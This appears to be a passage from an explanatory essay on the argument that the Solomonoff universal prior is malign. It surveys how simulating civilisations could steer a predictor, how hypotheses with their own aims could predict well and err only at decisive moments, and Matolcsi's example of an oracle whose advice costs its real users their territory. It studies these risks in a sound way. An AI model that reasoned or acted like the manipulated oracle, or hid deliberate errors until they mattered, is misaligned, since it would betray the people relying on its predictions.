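One commenter in the discussion of Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) proposed getting round this by changing the prior to include only programs of up to N bits, each run for at most T steps. This version is computable, and it has a similar limit on mistakes as long as some program within these bounds predicts the data well. If N and T are large enough, it includes universes with clever inhabitants, who could then have someone to influence.

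The inhabitants have only T steps, so they can't run this predictor in full, just as contestants in the Go search can't run the tournament. They may still be able to reason about it. One of ten experts advising a government can often guess what will make officials trust her without simulating the other nine. But this kind of reasoning may not be precise enough to match a stranger's camera data bit by bit.

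If T is realistic, the cut-off changes which programs do well. Another participant pointed out that the cut-off would probably exclude a simulation of our universe, so the best programs would no longer be theories of physics. The predictor might instead find an efficient learning program in its list, and that program could weigh hypotheses better or have aims of its own. Hubinger's argument about small circuits raises the same possibility.

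The guarantee that limits the predictor's mistakes doesn't rule out programs with their own aims. The first commenter thought the guarantee made the predictor safe, but a reply argued that such a program can predict perfectly for any length of time and make errors only when they matter. If the true data come from a 1,000-bit program, the guarantee allows up to 1,000 serious mistakes, and one may be enough to achieve the other program's aim. The guarantee also assumes that some program prints the data. There may be no such program if the world reacts to the predictor, which no program can compute.

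Reflective oracles avoid contradictions of this kind, and some participants in the debate suggest using them to model universes that contain predictors of universes. This doesn't necessarily help the inhabitants. If they do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, it answers at random, so their message is random too. If they transmit whatever it predicts, many messages are consistent, and they can't choose among them. They could avoid both problems by sending a message that doesn't depend on the oracle's answer, but they wanted to use the oracle to find out what to transmit.

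### Cost and competition

Finding people to influence could take vast amounts of computation that the inhabitants would rather spend on something else. Xu replied that they do most of this computation only once and can then influence many universes, and that some universes have so much computing power that simulating simpler ones uses little of it. Christiano was more cautious about data that depend on exact historical details, because predicting such data requires a very precise simulation. He accepted that the true prior might therefore be harmless when it has real data. An agent that only reasons about the prior could still be vulnerable, because it can't check those details any better than the inhabitants can.

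Many civilisations might try to influence the same decision in different directions. If their efforts cancelled out, none of them would have a reason to try. Xu doubts that the efforts would cancel out, because a program's weight falls so quickly with its length that one simple universe may outweigh all the others combined. Even if 100 civilisations had equal weight, each could take part with a probability of 1% and expect a hundredth of the gains. They could also settle on a compromise without communicating, if each could work out what the others would accept.

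Even if the manipulators' influences cancelled out, the predictor would not be accurate. If half the weight belongs to manipulators who write 0 and half to manipulators who write 1, the predictor gives 0 and 1 a probability of 50% each, even if the data clearly point to 0. The objection works only if the competition discourages manipulators from taking part. Christiano answers that they would stop joining once the rewards became too small, but that by then they would already have most of the weight.

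The user of the prior can also make manipulation harder. Xu suggests using precise historical data to choose the programming language. The inhabitants then can't tell which version of the prior the user has without simulating that history, so they lose the 20 to 30 bits they saved by aiming at favourable versions. This would not stop a civilisation that can run the simulation.

Another idea resembles refusing blackmail. If nobody acts on predictions from the universal prior, nobody gains by influencing it. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant argued that an agent with a good decision theory would give manipulators no reason to simulate it, because it would ignore them. Another objected that the agent acts on its beliefs, which include the manipulated predictions, so it sees them as facts about what will happen rather than as threats from outside. The objection seems right for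 an agent that applies the prior blindly. An agent that settles its policy before it sees any data could choose to ignore manipulators, but it would still need some other way to tell which of its predictions come from them.

### Why Cole Wyeth changed his mind

Wyeth had rejected the argument because he thought the universal prior weighs evidence correctly. He reasoned that if the prior gives significant probability to being in a simulation, we should too, and there is no manipulation to worry about. He changed his mind after conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat.

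He calls the universe of the person using the prior Predictoria, and the universe of the manipulators Adversaria. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, had given him a comparison in which both universes have the same laws of physics:

- The program for the real Predictoria contains the laws, Predictoria's starting state and a pointer to the right planet.
- The program for a simulated Predictoria contains the laws, Adversaria's starting state and a pointer to the right simulation.

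The simulation technology and the plan to intervene don't add to the length of the second program, because they develop from the starting state. Dai concluded that the two programs have nearly the same length, and that a trillion simulations would together outweigh the one real planet. The number of simulations seems to matter less than this suggests, because a pointer to one of a trillion needs about 40 bits. Without a shortcut to a particular simulation, the trillion together weigh about as much as one simulation that needs no pointer.

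Wyeth now thinks the pointers differ in length. He had thought they would be equally long as well, since Adversaria also has to single out the right planet. But Solomonoff induction models the predictor as outside the world, so its prior doesn't favor data from a sensor attached to a reasoner over data from a dust cloud or the inside of a star. The program for the real Predictoria therefore needs extra bits to specify this unlikely location. Adversaria's program can leave out most of those bits, because its inhabitants simulate only decision-makers. An embedded agent would already know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, so it wouldn't need an explanation for this.

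He compares the reasoning to an argument that someone who believes in a separate soul might accept. The argument is that it is surprising to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps another thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you. He shortens this to "I think, therefore God exists." The prior is open to this argument because it assigns too low a probability to being a reasoner.

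Wyeth nevertheless doubts that the argument works in practice, because Adversaria would have to meet so many conditions. It has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve there rather than being written into the program. This probably has to happen fairly early because, as Abram Demski noted, a pointer to a very late time may be long. The inhabitants then need enough computing power, some way to coordinate with rivals, and a strong interest in universes they will never reach. Wyeth suspects that this interest is a philosophical mistake. Predictoria has to be computable, and it must reason about Adversaria despite having far less computing power than its idealised prior.

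The threat also fades with time. A program in which the inhabitants intervene has to specify when they do so, either directly or through their reasoning. Fewer than 2^20 moments (about a million) can be described in under 20 bits, so among a trillion moments, at most about one in a million can be. Predictoria should therefore eventually learn that nobody is intervening, though this could take a long time and helps little at an important moment that is easy to describe. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and he isn't sure whether the question matters outside theory.

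### Is the universal prior essential?

David Matolcsi (2024) thinks it does not. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, he imagines a superintelligent oracle that always predicts honestly. Humanity is deciding whether to go to war with some aliens or give in to their demands, and asks the oracle which choice the president will approve of ten years later. By any ordinary calculation, war is more likely to win her approval.

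But the oracle recognises that a civilisation could run millions of simulations of an oracle facing this decision with few resources, and concludes that it is probably in one of them. It then works out what the simulators are likely to want, and finds that more civilisations share the aliens' values than ours. The simulators would therefore show it an approving president if it recommends giving in, and a disapproving one if it recommends war. So it predicts that giving in will win approval. The humans in the real world follow its advice and lose their territory.

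Matolcsi blames the humans for asking about probabilities when they should have asked about expected values. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 oracles in this situation are in simulations. In the real case, war wins approval 90% of the time and giving in 20% of the time, while the simulators always reward giving in and never war. Then:

- By probability alone, war scores 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, and giving in scores 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.9992.
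- If the real decision matters a million times more than a simulated one, war scores 0.001 × 1,000,000 × 0.9 = 900, and giving in scores 0.001 × 1,000,000 × 0.2 + 0.999 = about 201.

The ranking reverses although the probabilities are the same. Similarly, the Go contestant acts as though the search will pick it, because its choice makes no difference otherwise. Matolcsi makes his bets mostly as though he were in the real world, even though he thinks it quite likely that he isn't.

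He also notes that the oracle and the humans can disagree about how likely it is that they are in a simulation. A simulation that takes little compute might contain only the oracle and its observations. A farmer who loses his land because of the oracle's advice has good evidence that he isn't in such a simulation, since nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to fool an oracle. But the oracle has observed only one sentence from the farmer, and a simulation could include that sentence without the rest of his life.

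Matolcsi thinks the universal prior comes in only if the universe is infinite. There would then be infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so we couldn't just count them, and the universal prior provides a way to weigh them instead. It gives more weight to moments that are easier to describe, which he finds strange. A friend who accepts this weighting told him that making the hottest object in the known universe had been good for our souls, because it made our experiences easier to point to.

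A reviewer of Xu's post reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In the reviewer's opinion, any powerful reasoner is at risk if it prefers simple explanations, treats its hypotheses as claims about its own observations, and can work out what kinds of civilisations simple universes contain. Penalising running time would not remove the risk, and stopping whenever the leading hypotheses disagree would not help either. A predictor that stops at every slight disagreement never does anything, while one that tolerates small disagreements will ignore the true hypothesis if it gives the manipulators' hypothesis astronomically more weight. The reviewer expects a robust defence to require a reasoner that treats itself as part of the world, which fits Wyeth's diagnosis.

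Another participant answered that it is hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this type, since one can always doubt that it is the right way to think. This is a reasonable reply for people, and perhaps for an oracle that learned to reason from them. But such doubt doesn't affect the universal prior, whose weights follow from its definition. If the programs with inhabitants really are shorter, its predictions must follow theirs. The broader argument shows that other reasoners could make the same mistake, but not that they must.

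### Influence through weight

In the Go search, a program has an effect only if the searchers pick it or one of its twins, and then it makes every move. In Solomonoff induction, every program that still matches the data has some effect. Suppose there are ten such programs of equal length, and three print 1 next while seven print 0. Someone who picks one at random and follows it has a 30% chance of expecting a 1, whereas someone who weighs them all always gives 1 a probability of 30%.

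The two methods have the same average, but they can lead to different decisions. Suppose she acts only if she thinks a 1 is more likely than a 0. If three of the ten programs print 1, she acts three times in ten with a random pick and never with weighting. If six print 1, she acts six times in ten with a random pick and every time with weighting. Under weighting, manipulators therefore need enough weight to change the decision, but once they have it, the programs with a different output can't prevent the change.

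Weighting programs also makes it easier for copies to work together. The same universe appears in many programs, which differ only in how they read its output. The inhabitants don't need to know which of these programs they are in, because their signal affects every program that reads it, and the predictor counts the weights of all those programs together.

However, the inhabitants have a harder time keeping their influence. The tournament ends before anyone uses the Go player. After that, whenever a position has two winning moves, it can choose either one. The predictor keeps testing its programs while it uses them, and each next bit has only one correct value. If the inhabitants print a 1 and the next bit is a 0, the predictor discards their program permanently, so they can deviate from the data only once.

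The one exception is an agent such as AIXI, which also predicts what would follow from actions it might take. If the inhabitants falsely predict that an action will be disastrous, the agent never takes it, and their program keeps all its weight, like the rich trader who bet against the $10 bill.
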